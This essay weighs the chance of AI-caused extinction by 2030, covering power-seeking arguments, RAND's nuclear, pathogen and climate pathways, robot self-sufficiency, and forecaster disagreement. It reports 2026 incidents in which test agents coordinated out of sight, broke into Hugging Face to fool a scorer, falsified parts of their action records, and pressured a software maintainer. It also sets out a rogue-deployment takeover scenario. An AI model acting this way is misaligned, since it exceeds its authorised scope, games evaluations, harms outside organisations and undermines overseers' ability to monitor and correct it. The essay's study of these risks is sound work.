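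Those who expect catastrophe usually argue that AI will be misaligned. Thorstad accepts that some misalignment is likely, since even an AI that put slightly too much value on people drinking green tea would count as misaligned. Training has also gone wrong in practice. Researchers rewarded one simple agent for seeing fewer dry tomato plants, and it put a bucket over its head instead of watering them. Another, trained to open chests with keys, collected keys and ignored the chests when keys were plentiful. But Thorstad says no known example comes close to the degree of misalignment that a catastrophe would require.

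Thorstad also doubts that language models would go wrong in this way. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagined a superintelligence that is told to cure cancer as fast as possible and gives everyone tumours to test drugs on them. When Thorstad put this plan to GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, the reply rejected it and said the aim would be to save lives without causing needless harm. Training on vast amounts of human writing gives models a good deal of information about what people mean and what they consider wrong, so developers don't have to specify a goal as a bare formula. Thorstad adds that it isn't obvious we should think of artificial agents as having goals and optimising for them.

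Some researchers have tried to prove mathematically that AI would seek power. Thorstad examines a well-known attempt from 2021 by Alexander Turner and colleagues, which works by counting possible sets of values. In a much simplified version, an agent can either shut down, which leads to one outcome, or carry on, which lets it choose among nine others. If the ten outcomes are given different values at random, shutdown has the highest value one time in ten, so the agent does better by carrying on nine times in ten. If carrying on led to 99 outcomes instead of nine, it would be better 99 times in 100.

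The counting is correct, but training doesn't assign values at random. Thorstad imagines choosing between helping an old lady across the street and robbing her. Adding blackmail and murder to his options greatly increases the number of possible sets of values under which he would commit a crime, but it hardly makes him more likely to commit one. He also describes a "Dreamland", a large set of harmless internal states, such as counting sheep, that an agent can enter but never leave. By Turner's style of counting, most agents would go there. If that seems implausible, there is reason to distrust the same counting when it is used to predict that agents would resist shutdown.

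These objections work well against the claim that almost any capable AI would seek power regardless of its training, but they leave open what training produces. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds some truth in instrumental convergence but thinks it may not help much with prediction, because we often can't say which of an agent's options gives it more power until we know its final goals. He thinks it is more useful for predicting the behaviour of agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power. If so, the argument is weaker for the systems researchers can test now than for the superintelligence that worries Hubinger, and good behaviour in present models is only modestly reassuring.

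### What happened at Hugging Face

Thorstad's paper is dated June 2026. In July, OpenAI was using a set of tasks called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could exploit weaknesses in software. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each supposed to work in its own sandbox, a computing environment sealed off from the others. About 95% of the agents involved in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release. The rest ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

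OpenAI later let two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, study the records on its premises for six days. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents found one another on an improvised message board. In less than a week they posted more than 70,000 messages and files. They divided up the work, and some passed on their notes when they were running out of time. About 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. At the attack's height, more than 90% of the agents active on the board were taking part. The attacking agents gained control of many of the company's servers and copied some private data.

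Many of these agents had tasks that were probably impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the test had 898 tasks, including 198 that none of its models had ever solved. Those 198 were 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. The agents rarely gave up, and some tried riskier ways to pass as they spent more effort on a task.

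Fortune reported in late July that the agents had been looking for answers to the test in Hugging Face's data. Wijk and colleagues, however, found that the agents broke in mainly to learn how an automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. The agents already had a general way to produce correct answers without doing the tasks, but they believed that the scorer would also check how they had got them.

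The investigators used AI to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It tagged 97 as interested in the scorer, which was the main motive for about 60. Roughly 30 were mainly after solutions or records of other agents' attempts. The attack gained the agents nothing, because OpenAI's scorer didn't make the check they feared and they could have passed by handing in the answers they already had.

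### What the agents' reasoning tells us

The investigators could read each agent's *chain of thought*, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. They reported no agent that set out to injure anyone. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account of the attack, told Fortune that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously. The agents' plans hardly involved people. At least a fifth of the agents showed an interest in altering the records of their actions, and about 7% falsified small parts of them, but they did this to fool the scorer. The investigators found only rare and weak attempts to avoid detection by people.

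Indifference to people isn't very reassuring, though, because the paperclip AI harms people without hating them. More worryingly, many agents recognised that the attack was out of bounds and carried on. One noted that it was exceeding the intended scope, then reasoned: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." In about 1,300 transcripts, the investigators found between three and six in which an agent considered alerting a human, but none of those agents did.

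This weakens Thorstad's evidence from GPT-4o, which only shows how a model answers questions about right and wrong. The July agents could also recognize when they were doing something they shouldn't, but they usually did it anyway.

Some agents read the message board, called the attack unethical and left. One avoided deleting or restarting Hugging Face's machines because of the ethical risk, but kept using stolen credentials. Another asked the board whether it could email a researcher to request access to some data, and complied when a fellow agent vetoed the email as manipulation of a real person. Training had evidently given these systems some limits, but few of the agents on the board refused to break into a company.

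Their behaviour supports the prediction of instrumental convergence that agents will seek resources more strongly than its prediction that they will protect themselves. Of the 100 agents, 66 showed a general interest in gaining shared infrastructure or login credentials, which are useful for many purposes. They were much less attached to their own survival. Several volunteered for experiments that were likely to end their run or ruin their chance of passing, because the others would learn something. One volunteer was told to go ahead only if it accepted "permadeath", a video-game term for irreversible death. This counts against the idea that every capable agent will resist being shut down. But some of these volunteers reasoned that they had little chance of passing anyway. What they learned could also outlast them on the board, and shutting down one agent doesn't stop a project that hundreds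 of others are continuing.

The records also support doubts about whether language models have stable goals. One agent hesitated to harm a company outside its task, but went ahead after another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. Others observed that they had drifted from their own tasks into working for the "swarm". OpenAI lists the agents' tendency to adopt one another's goals among the causes of the incident. Systems so easily diverted would probably struggle to follow a secret plan for years. But a system without firm goals can also pick up a dangerous one from another agent, even if its developers never gave it one.

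The records were so large that the investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, to sort and summarise them. They warn that it may have described the agents' behaviour too favourably, and they couldn't rule out that it lied. They also didn't study whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. Their findings describe how the agents behaved while trying to pass a test, and we can't infer from them how the same agents would treat a person who was keeping them from something they needed.

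### Training and missing safeguards

OpenAI traces much of the behaviour to how it trained the internal model. During one of the model's training runs, agents increasingly searched for hidden files and probed the systems around them, and the training then reinforced this. Agents also sent each other more unauthorised messages. OpenAI thinks this began when it trained agents to work together on some tasks, and they continued to do so on tasks they were supposed to do alone.

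OpenAI's model made the same kind of mistake as the agent that collected keys, but it is far more capable. Thorstad expects such mistakes to become rarer as systems improve and train in a wider range of situations. The July incident is evidence against relying on that, although communicating with other agents without permission is very far from having the goal of disempowering humanity.

OpenAI also made mistakes that had little to do with the agents' goals. It had left out many of the safeguards it uses in its products. When it later repeated the test with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software around the model, the tendency to compromise infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100. The system that monitors agents' reasoning wasn't running during the original tests either. OpenAI says the current version of that system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the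 break-in.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had failed to act on several earlier signs that its models were escaping their test environments. Some staff saw agents using a message board in late May, but the people who dealt with a related outage in July didn't know what it meant.

Even a hundredfold improvement can leave many failures, because AI companies run enormous numbers of agents. Suppose safeguards cut the share of runs that go wrong from one in 20 to one in 2,000. Out of 100,000 runs, 50 would still go wrong. That may be tolerable if each failure is a minor breach that somebody can repair, but not if a single failure could let a superintelligence escape, which is why Yudkowsky and Soares think engineers will get only one attempt.

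### Other incidents in 2026

Like OpenAI, Anthropic lost control of some of its tests. At the end of July, it disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations, Anadolu Agency reported. If a model attacks a real company because it thinks the company is part of the exercise, the attack is better evidence of a flaw in the test than of disregard for rules. This mistake doesn't explain the behaviour of the Hugging Face agents, since many had noted that Hugging Face was outside their task.

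On 28 July, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) noticed unusual data leaving its research systems during a cybersecurity test. In ten of the test's 122 runs, an agent had taken unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions. Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, quotes its finding that 17 came from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two from GPT-5.6 Sol.

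In one case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to pressure its maintainer, who refused. By contrast, an agent in the Hugging Face attack had vetoed even a polite email to a researcher. *Incident Report* (Willison, 2026) quotes AISI's technical paper, which states that the attempts were unsuccessful and that AISI knew of no real-world harm. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* warns against treating ten runs in 122 as a failure rate for commercial products, because AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and turned off some safeguards.

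In September, OpenAI disclosed six more cases of "unexpected or concerning" behaviour, according to The Indian Express's *How ‘rogue’ AI agents became a ‘warning shot’ about humans losing control*. Later that month, Reuters cited a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. The problem had therefore persisted after the first fixes that followed the Hugging Face attack, but this time OpenAI found it before release. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

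By October, governments were treating these events as a separate category. According to Eurasia Review, three US agencies published voluntary guidance on 16 October that defines a "control incident" as a significant action by a highly capable agent that breaches the limits on its task or on human oversight without an operator or attacker directing it.

Anthropic nevertheless rates the misalignment risk from Claude Opus 5.5, which it released in September, as "low". The company is judging its own product, but its rating is consistent with Hubinger's view that the risk from present models is low. A model can break out of a badly built test and still be too weak, or too well monitored, to do catastrophic damage.

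### Two readings of the same incidents

Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, gave her personal view soon after their report came out. She had expected to find a few agents that had escaped separately and tried to steal an answer key. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026), she writes that the incident feels "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover" compared with the cheating publicly known six months before. The figure is her rough measure of how large, cooperative, ambitious and deceptive the misbehaviour was, and can't be used as a probability.

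Cotra thinks another jump of the same size could lead agents to set up a *rogue deployment*, in which copies of a model keep running inside an AI company without its knowledge. She expected the best agents to be able to do this within about six months. They could then draw newer, stronger models into the group and weaken the systems meant to catch them. As the company handed over more of its work, the group could gain control of the development of later AI. Governments and armies might also depend on that AI by then. She acknowledges that the July agents weren't trying very hard to hide from people, but thinks they easily could have.

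Others attribute the same events to a mundane failure. Colin Shea-Blymyer, a researcher at Georgetown University, discussing credentials for four outside accounts that the agents had reached, said it "wasn't so much a breach as the front door was left open". The Next Web's *The AI that hacked Hugging Face keeps looking less like a mastermind* quotes him in arguing against panic. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) objects that the word "rogue" treats software as a person and obscures important issues. The security expert Bruce Schneier prefers "genie behavior", presumably after the genie who grants the literal wish rather than the intended one.

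These descriptions conflict less than they appear to. A commenter on Cotra's post suggested that the agents were simply trying very hard to complete their tasks, and that communicating, hiding information and influencing the evaluator had become useful for this. The commenter offered this as an alternative to "rogue agency", but it is almost exactly what the theory of instrumental convergence predicts.

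The two sides disagree about what will happen as systems become more capable. If the incidents were ordinary engineering failures, companies can remove the impossible tasks, close the security gaps, turn on monitoring and reward agents for stopping when they are stuck. OpenAI is doing all of this. Incidents should then become rarer or milder, as accidents did in aviation. People in Cotra's camp also expect fewer visible incidents, but partly because agents will get better at hiding them. A year with few visible incidents would therefore do little to settle the disagreement unless outsiders could also check for undetected ones.

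The engineering reading better explains why these incidents happened, because nearly all of them took place in tests with missing safeguards, unintended internet access or both. It is less convincing as a reason to expect safety in future. Nobody told the agents to organise, and the company running them took more than a week to discover what they were doing to Hugging Face. Companies will probably make mistakes in future tests too, and the agents in them will be stronger.

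### From breaking rules to killing everyone

The International AI Safety Report, published in February 2026, five months before the attack, describes loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. The report concluded that systems at the time lacked the abilities for this but were improving at some of the relevant ones, such as working autonomously. It also noted that experts disagree widely about how likely loss of control is.

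The July incident doesn't overturn that conclusion, because OpenAI lost control of its agents for a time but could still regain it. Hugging Face locked the remaining agents out on 13 July, and OpenAI began to shut down the test runs on 19 July after a security alert. But the agents had already worked together and got around restrictions more skillfully than most people expected, including Cotra, who studies such risks for a living.

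Extinction would require several things that were absent from these incidents. The July agents broke rules to get a passing mark, a goal they could have achieved completely and that killing people would not have helped them reach. An AI would have an instrumental reason to kill everyone only if its goal continued after the task was over and was so large that people got in the way. Companies might produce such a goal by training AI on longer and more open-ended work, but that is a prediction about future systems.

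The AI would also have to prefer killing people to controlling them. Cotra's scenario ends with AI systems holding hard power, and by then people might be able to do little to stop them. If so, the AI systems would not need to kill people to prevent interference, which is one of the two main reasons they might do so. The other is that people use land and energy, which matters only to an AI that wants nearly all of both and places almost no value on human life. If training leaves even a mild and imperfect concern for people, as the vetoed email suggests it sometimes does, an AI might keep them alive, since it would be giving up little. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that a concern learned from human text could become unrecognisable in a much more intelligent system.

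Researchers could test part of this by giving models the chance, in a safe simulation, to cause severe harm in pursuit of a goal. Wijk and colleagues list this among the questions they didn't investigate. It would be a serious warning if a model took that chance, but a refusal would be harder to interpret because models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, according to the International AI Safety Report.

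## Whether an AI could kill everyone in the time left

Even if by 2028 there were an AI far more capable than any person, and its goal were easier to reach with nobody around, it would still have to kill more than eight billion people, including any it missed at first, before the end of 2030. In September, Coxon wrote on X that it is "very difficult to convey specific scenarios" of how this would happen and that he needed to work on it, according to Gulf News' *Inside the fierce debate over whether AI could truly spell humanity's end*. The article also quotes Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a cybersecurity researcher who sits on OpenAI's Frontier Risk Council. He calls the doomsday arguments "sci-fi" and thinks they tempt AI companies because they help with recruitment.

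RAND, an American research organisation known for its Cold War work on nuclear strategy, had already tried to work out the details.

### How RAND tested the idea

In May 2025 RAND published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. Its lead author, the physical scientist Michael Vermeer, explained the method in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* in Scientific American. He and two colleagues, an engineer and a mathematician, started from the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and widely scattered. They tried to disprove it by working out how an AI might use nuclear weapons, engineered disease or changes to the climate. They didn't ask whether an AI would want to kill everyone, and they didn't count a collapse of civilisation that left survivors as extinction.

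Three unconvincing scenarios can't prove this hypothesis, because a fourth might be convincing and refute it. *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, a reply from the Existential Risk Observatory, argues that RAND gave no reason why a superintelligence would limit itself to those three methods. The criticism is fair, although a reader commented that a concrete example of another method would have strengthened the reply.

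RAND's team concluded that an AI would need four things to cause extinction, and would fail without any one of them:

1. The objective of causing human extinction.
2. Control over the physical systems that create the threat, such as weapons or chemical plants.
3. The ability to persuade or deceive people into helping, and to avoid detection for long enough.
4. The ability to keep running without people to maintain it.

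Vermeer thinks that somebody could create an AI with all four, perhaps unintentionally, and that it is "not absurd" to say AI could one day kill us all. He doesn't think this justifies stopping AI development, because people would have to give up large benefits to avoid a very uncertain catastrophe.

Soares would dispute the first requirement. He told Scripps News that the AI would need no malice, because people would die as a side effect of its expansion. RAND studied weapons, which someone must use deliberately, whereas Soares is describing the effects of construction. But an AI could build enough to kill everyone only if it already controlled most of the world's industry. Dropping the first requirement therefore makes the second and fourth more demanding, and those two take the most time to meet.

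### Why the last survivors are the hardest to kill

Vermeer points out that a disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and that a few thousand might be enough for the species to recover. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, extinction meant a world population below 5,000. To reduce the population from 8.3 billion to that level, an AI would have to kill all but one person in every 1.7 million.

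Killing people would also get harder as fewer remained. Most people live in or near towns and have regular contact with others, which spreads disease. The last few hundred thousand would include islanders, ships' crews, staff at Antarctic stations and farmers in remote valleys, and they would know that something was killing people. RAND expects communities to isolate themselves when they hear of a plague that could end the species. An AI would then have to reach each of those communities separately while the transport, communications and electricity it relied on were breaking down.

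Combining methods would make killing everyone easier. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* quotes RAND's report as saying that "a capable adversarial actor might choose to employ multiple methods together". RAND also warns that a few survivors of a collapsed society would be much more vulnerable to the next natural disaster. That is a realistic route to extinction, but probably a slow one. If an AI killed 99.99% of people in 2030 and the last survivor died in 2060, the prediction of extinction by 2030 would be false.

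### Nuclear war

RAND found no plausible way for AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons. Nine countries have a little over 12,000 warheads in total. Vermeer writes that even if an AI launched all of them, the explosions couldn't reach everyone and the fallout couldn't cover all of the world's usable farmland. Even fires in the places with the most fuel would put less ash into the air than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs. He expects such a war would be cataclysmic, but that some people would survive. This contradicts the common belief, repeated by Scripps News, that the world's nuclear weapons could kill all human life.

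The report considers three ways in which AI might start a nuclear war. A government could give AI a role in the decision to launch. An AI could also deceive leaders with propaganda or false technical data, such as signs of an incoming attack, or break into the control systems. According to Gulf News, RAND concluded that strict safeguards rule this out "at present", but that this could change if governments build AI into their decisions or an AI gains access without permission.

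Khlaaf stresses that nuclear facilities have no connection to the public internet and that their engineers work to much stricter standards than ordinary software companies. Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iranian nuclear facilities, had to enter on a USB drive, but it still got in because people go in and out of isolated facilities. Isolation also offers less protection against deception, since an AI that convinced a president that missiles were coming wouldn't need access to the launch system.

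Herbert Lin of Stanford University, who advises the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* on nuclear risk, told Scripps News that "precious few AI people" know anything about nuclear weapons or even worry about them. He accepts that AI makes some dangers worse, but thinks most of the risk lies in the weapons themselves. His complaint is a reason to trust AI researchers less on this subject, whether they are alarmed or reassuring.

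Soares replies that he fears an AI that could "start from almost nothing" and end up with its own nuclear weapons, or with something more advanced, rather than one that takes over existing weapons. Khlaaf's point about isolation doesn't apply to that scenario, but the scenario would be harder to complete by 2030. The United States needed about three years to build the first atomic bombs with the resources of the world's largest economy, and an AI starting from almost nothing would first have to acquire resources on a similar scale.

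An AI would also have a selfish reason to avoid nuclear war, which would destroy many of the power stations, factories and data centres it needed. The Existential Risk Observatory notes that RAND treated deception and unauthorised access as serious risks, and that these fell short of extinction risks only because a single nuclear winter probably wouldn't kill everyone. That distinction matters for a forecast of extinction, though it will seem unimportant to someone worried about billions of deaths.

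### Engineered disease

RAND was less sure about disease. According to The Sociable, the report said the team couldn't determine whether this scenario was a likely extinction risk but couldn't rule it out. Vermeer's article goes slightly further and calls it a plausible extinction threat if the AI could also reach communities that isolated themselves. After designing a pathogen on a computer, the AI would need human help, or robots that could do many kinds of physical work, to make and release it.

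Xing, who has doctorates in microbiology and computer science, thinks people underestimate the physical work. He compares it to building a Lego model without instructions, where the order and temperature matter and one misplaced piece makes the whole model collapse. If a good design were enough, he says, developing drugs would be easy. He also says that plans for chemical weapons are already on the internet, but the weapons remain rare because governments control the supplies and enforce the law.

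Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, answers that the AI could get people to do the work. Scientists already ask AI which experiments to run, and he finds it easy to imagine a much more intelligent system tricking somebody into making and releasing a virus. Soares suggests that an AI might not need to trick anyone if it could use an automated laboratory.

Larsen's reply weakens the second half of Xing's argument more than the first. A scientist who believes a project is harmless has no reason to fear the police. But the experiments would still fail as often as honest ones do, and the AI would have to keep up the deception through every failure. The rarity of chemical attacks is also weaker evidence than Xing suggests, because it may partly reflect how few people want to kill on that scale. If so, we don't know how well the controls would work against an AI that was trying to.

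### Tests of AI help in biology

The best experiment on this subject supports Xing's emphasis on practical skill, at least for beginners. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned each person to use either the internet only or the internet and the best mid-2025 models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters turned off. Over eight weeks, the participants worked alone on five tasks resembling steps in the production of a virus.

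The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). A difference this small could easily be due to chance.

That doesn't show that AI was useless, because so few people succeeded that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect even if AI had doubled the odds. Hong and colleagues had expected about 40% of the AI group and 19% of the other group to succeed. Pooling all five tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74, which would mean that AI made success less likely, to 2.62. People with AI also got further at 21 of the 22 stages tracked. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, presumably because it is easier to learn handwork by watching someone do it.

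The trial was easier than a real attempt in one way, because participants didn't have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the steps into one project. But the researchers warn against treating their result as a worst case, because AI models keep improving and people may get better at using them. The trial also provides little evidence about Larsen's scenario, in which the AI deceives a trained scientist rather than teaching a beginner.

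Tests of written work gave more worrying results. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (dated 18 December 2025 in the UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet*, 2025) found that non-experts using AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable plan for a difficult biology experiment, compared with using the internet alone. The best models were also up to 90% better than human experts at giving advice when an experiment went wrong. Yet the beginners in the trial could use similar models and mostly failed. A workable plan evidently isn't enough for most beginners to succeed, though the gap between planning an experiment and carrying it out could narrow if robots did more of the laboratory work.

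Anthropic said in its June 2026 *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that the model hadn't crossed the company's threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. In September it said it had blocked attempts to use its AI for research that could have led to biological weapons. In one case, reported by Gulf News, Claude refused to help with a proposal to make a virus progressively more harmful. Anthropic noted that such work could also lead to better vaccines, so a dangerous request can look much like a legitimate one.

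All this evidence concerns people using AI, and most of it concerns whether AI would help them make something harmful at all. Even if a system greatly helped a well-funded group do that, the group would still need a way to kill the last survivors. The results are a good reason to worry about a pandemic before 2031, but much weaker evidence that one would kill everybody.

### Deliberate heating of the planet

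RAND's team doubted that AI could cause extinction by speeding up ordinary climate change, because people would move to whatever places remained habitable, even the poles. But other greenhouse gases are far more powerful, and some last for centuries. Vermeer estimates that a few hundred million tonnes of them, less than the weight of plastic the world makes in a year, would make the whole Earth uninhabitable. The report called this "a true extinction threat" and a possible refutation of its hypothesis. It also said AI's contribution was unclear, since people could make the gases themselves.

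This pathway is RAND's strongest case for extinction, and people would have nowhere to hide from the heat. But it is also the pathway least likely to be complete within the four years to 2030. The AI would have to set up chemical production on the scale of the plastics industry, which took decades to grow, and keep it secret from international monitors. The planet would then take time to heat up, because the oceans absorb heat slowly.

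### Taking control first

The Existential Risk Observatory thinks RAND set too strict a test by asking how an AI could kill everyone directly. It argues that an AI could first take control without killing many people, then cause extinction by any means it chose. In 1940, the bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 people and led the Netherlands, a country of nine million, to surrender. An AI could similarly take over by showing enough strength to make resistance pointless, or by manipulating what people believe and paying them to do what it wanted.

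The Dutch example is evidence that a population can lose control without losing many lives. But the conqueror also left almost everyone alive, at least at first, because a working country was useful to it. The argument supports extinction at some point much more than extinction by 2030. A defender of the article writes in the comments that there would be "no hurry", because an AI that had taken control could wait for billions of years. If so, a takeover in 2029 would give us little reason to expect extinction the following year.

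People might not notice that they had lost control. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), the policy researcher Benjamin Boudreaux describes work with the RAND mathematician Alvin Moon on how AI could gradually erode people's ability to set and pursue their own goals. This erosion might feel like a convenience, he says, as AI came to shape all the options people had. If it were permanent and severe, it would be an existential catastrophe, but it could happen without anyone dying.

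### An AI's dependence on human industry

An AI trying to avoid being switched off would benefit from having copies on many computers. The AI Security Institute runs simplified tests of some of the skills this would take, and models' success rates rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025. The institute found no evidence that models tried to copy themselves unprompted. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* quotes the institute's judgement that models are "currently unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions", partly because they struggle to gain and keep access to new computers. The institute's report covered models released up to October 2025. OpenAI's agents have since gained control of many of Hugging Face's servers, so models probably struggle less with this now.

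Copying solves only the software half of the problem. Copies in a thousand data centres would all stop if the electricity did, and people run the power stations. RAND noted that if an attack killed enough people, the infrastructure AI now depends on "would almost certainly shut down". According to Gulf News, Amodei warned in September that AI agents working together might be only months away from being able to seize the internet and do billions of dollars of damage. If those agents disabled power grids in a cyberattack, many people could die, but the agents would also cut off their own electricity.

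In a January 2026 essay, Cotra calls the missing condition a *self-sufficient AI population*, meaning a set of AI systems and supporting machines that could keep making copies of itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. Just to keep running, the AIs would need robots to repair power lines, cooling systems and buildings. To grow, they would have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon, make chips and build new data centres and power stations. They would need all this before they killed the last person, she writes, or they "would be taking themselves down with us".

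She thought such a population might exist within five years, by about the end of 2030, and more likely than not would exist within ten. She debated this in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* with the technology journalist Timothy B. Lee, who gave it less than a 10% chance within 20 years and thought 50 years was more likely.

Neither gave a probability for 2030, but we can get a rough idea by spreading their figures evenly over time, using exactly 50% for Cotra and 10% for Lee:

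Cotra: 1 − 0.50^(5/10) ≈ 29% within five years

Lee: 1 − 0.90^(5/20) ≈ 2.6% within five years

Both results are probably too high, since robots and factories take time to build and the chance should be lower in the early years. For an AI that wants to survive, the probability of extinction by 2030 can't exceed the probability of self-sufficiency by then, and should be a good deal lower, because the AI would also have to want people dead and have time left to kill them.

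### The robots it would need by 2030

Cotra and Lee disagree mainly about what is holding robots back. Cotra thinks it is more likely to be their software than their bodies, in which case a much better AI could quickly make existing robots useful. Lee thinks the bodies are also far from good enough. A human hand is full of touch sensors and can pick up an object without crushing it, while today's robots struggle with that kind of work. A human body can also last for decades and heal small injuries, whereas a robot that needs a new elbow motor every week would need someone to replace it each time.

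Lee's experience as a reporter has made him cautious. Six years earlier he had watched small delivery robots carry lunches around a university campus, and thought they would soon be everywhere. The company behind them has grown, but the robots still aren't everywhere. Lee expects that once somebody has built a humanoid robot with all the abilities of a person, it will take another 10 to 20 years to produce 100 million or more that are cheap and easy to repair.

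Cotra supposes that companies make about 10,000 humanoid robots a year, and thinks an AI civilisation of reasonable size would need millions of machines. If production starts at 10,000 in 2026 and doubles every year, the total reaches 310,000 by the end of 2030, passes a million in 2032 and passes 100 million in 2039. Manufacturers would have to nearly triple production every year to make a million robots by the end of 2030, and increase it almost tenfold every year to make 100 million.

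A million robots by 2030 is therefore possible, if they work well enough to be worth buying. Governments could speed this up by converting car factories, as they did to make weapons in the Second World War. The "race" ending of *AI 2027* relies on this kind of rapid mobilisation. Soares sees Elon Musk's plan for an army of robots that build more robots as a potential weak point, because people might not notice when they lose the ability to switch the AI off. But Scripps News points out that Musk has repeatedly missed his own deadlines for bringing his Optimus robot to market.

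An AI would need know-how as well as numbers. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because thousands of workers know things about particular machines that nobody has written down. Cotra replies that companies will train AI on this knowledge because automating the work is profitable, and that a very capable AI could learn the rest by trial and error. She may be right about an AI with ten years to learn, but one that arrived in 2028 would have to master chip-making, mining, power generation and robot repair in about two years, in factories that people were still running.

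An AI could shorten the list by keeping some people alive to work. They might wear cameras and earpieces and follow its instructions. Cotra suggested it might need only thousands of them. Lee thought it would need tens of millions, because many small jobs in many places still need a person. Lee hopes people wouldn't put up with this. If they did, the AI would take over the world much sooner, but it would also have a reason to prevent human extinction.

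A superintelligence might instead bypass robots altogether. Cotra and Soares take seriously the idea that it could invent tiny machines, perhaps partly biological, that copy themselves from common materials. Lee accepts that enough intelligence might eventually produce something like this, but thinks it could take decades. Cotra finds it hard to give this route a very low probability, because the limits of existing factories don't apply to technology that nobody has invented. Inventing such machines would still require experiments, which an AI can't finish just by thinking faster. Much of the case for extinction by 2030 depends on this route, because it is the main way to avoid years of ordinary construction.

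### An AI that didn't care about surviving

An AI might be willing to kill everyone even if that meant its own end. Several agents in the Hugging Face attack volunteered for experiments that were likely to end their run. An AI that didn't care about surviving wouldn't need chip factories to keep itself running, so it wouldn't have to wait for them before acting.

RAND listed the ability to run without people as a requirement because somebody or something would have to track down the survivors after society began to collapse. Power stations and data centres could start to fail within days or weeks of losing their staff, while people in remote places could hold out for years. An AI that did not need to outlast humanity could do without an economy that could grow forever, but it would still need either a method that kept killing after it had shut down, or robots and power supplies that lasted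 until the last person was dead.

It would also have less reason to kill everyone. An AI that is about to shut down gains little from taking people's land and energy or stopping them from interfering. The exceptions are an AI whose goal is to kill people, most likely because somebody gave it that goal, and one that could finish its task before the power failed and didn't care what happened afterwards.

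An AI might also mistakenly believe that its robots could keep the power on, and learn otherwise only after killing the people who knew how. Lee's point about unwritten knowledge makes this mistake easier to imagine, since the AI couldn't read about what it was missing. But an AI clever enough to defeat humanity would presumably see the danger and test its independence first, perhaps by running a few power stations and chip factories for a year without human help. That would use up much of the time left before 2031, and people might notice.

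## Why experts who see the same evidence stay apart

People can know all these arguments and still give estimates that differ a hundredfold. This may be because the two sides have never properly listened to each other. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tested that explanation by paying 22 people who disagreed about AI to argue with one another for eight weeks.

### Eight weeks of argument

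*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes an *adversarial collaboration*, in which opponents work together to find out what would change their minds. Eleven participants were sceptics who had put the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament. Nine of these sceptics were superforecasters. The other eleven participants were concerned about AI, and were either safety researchers or generalists who knew the subject well. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the study, recommended many of this second group.

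The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the typical concerned participant spent 31. Participants argued on a forum and had a video call every two weeks with someone from the other group. On each call, both people had to summarise the other's view.

The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The institute defined this as extinction, or a collapse that kept humanity below a million people or the world economy at about a hundredth of its present size for at least a million years. This is narrower than the usual meaning because it excludes a future in which billions of people live under permanent AI control.

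At the start, the median concerned participant gave this a 25% chance and the median sceptic 0.10%. After eight weeks, the medians were 20% and 0.12%. Six of the concerned participants had lowered their estimates and none had raised them, but three of those six attributed the change to how governments and the public were responding to AI that spring, not to anything the sceptics had told them.

The disagreement doesn't seem to come from misunderstanding. In a survey at the end, each group's list of the other's best arguments largely matched the other group's own list. But a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary noticed that the sceptics had left out one of the concerned group's arguments, that humanity would survive only if many things went right.

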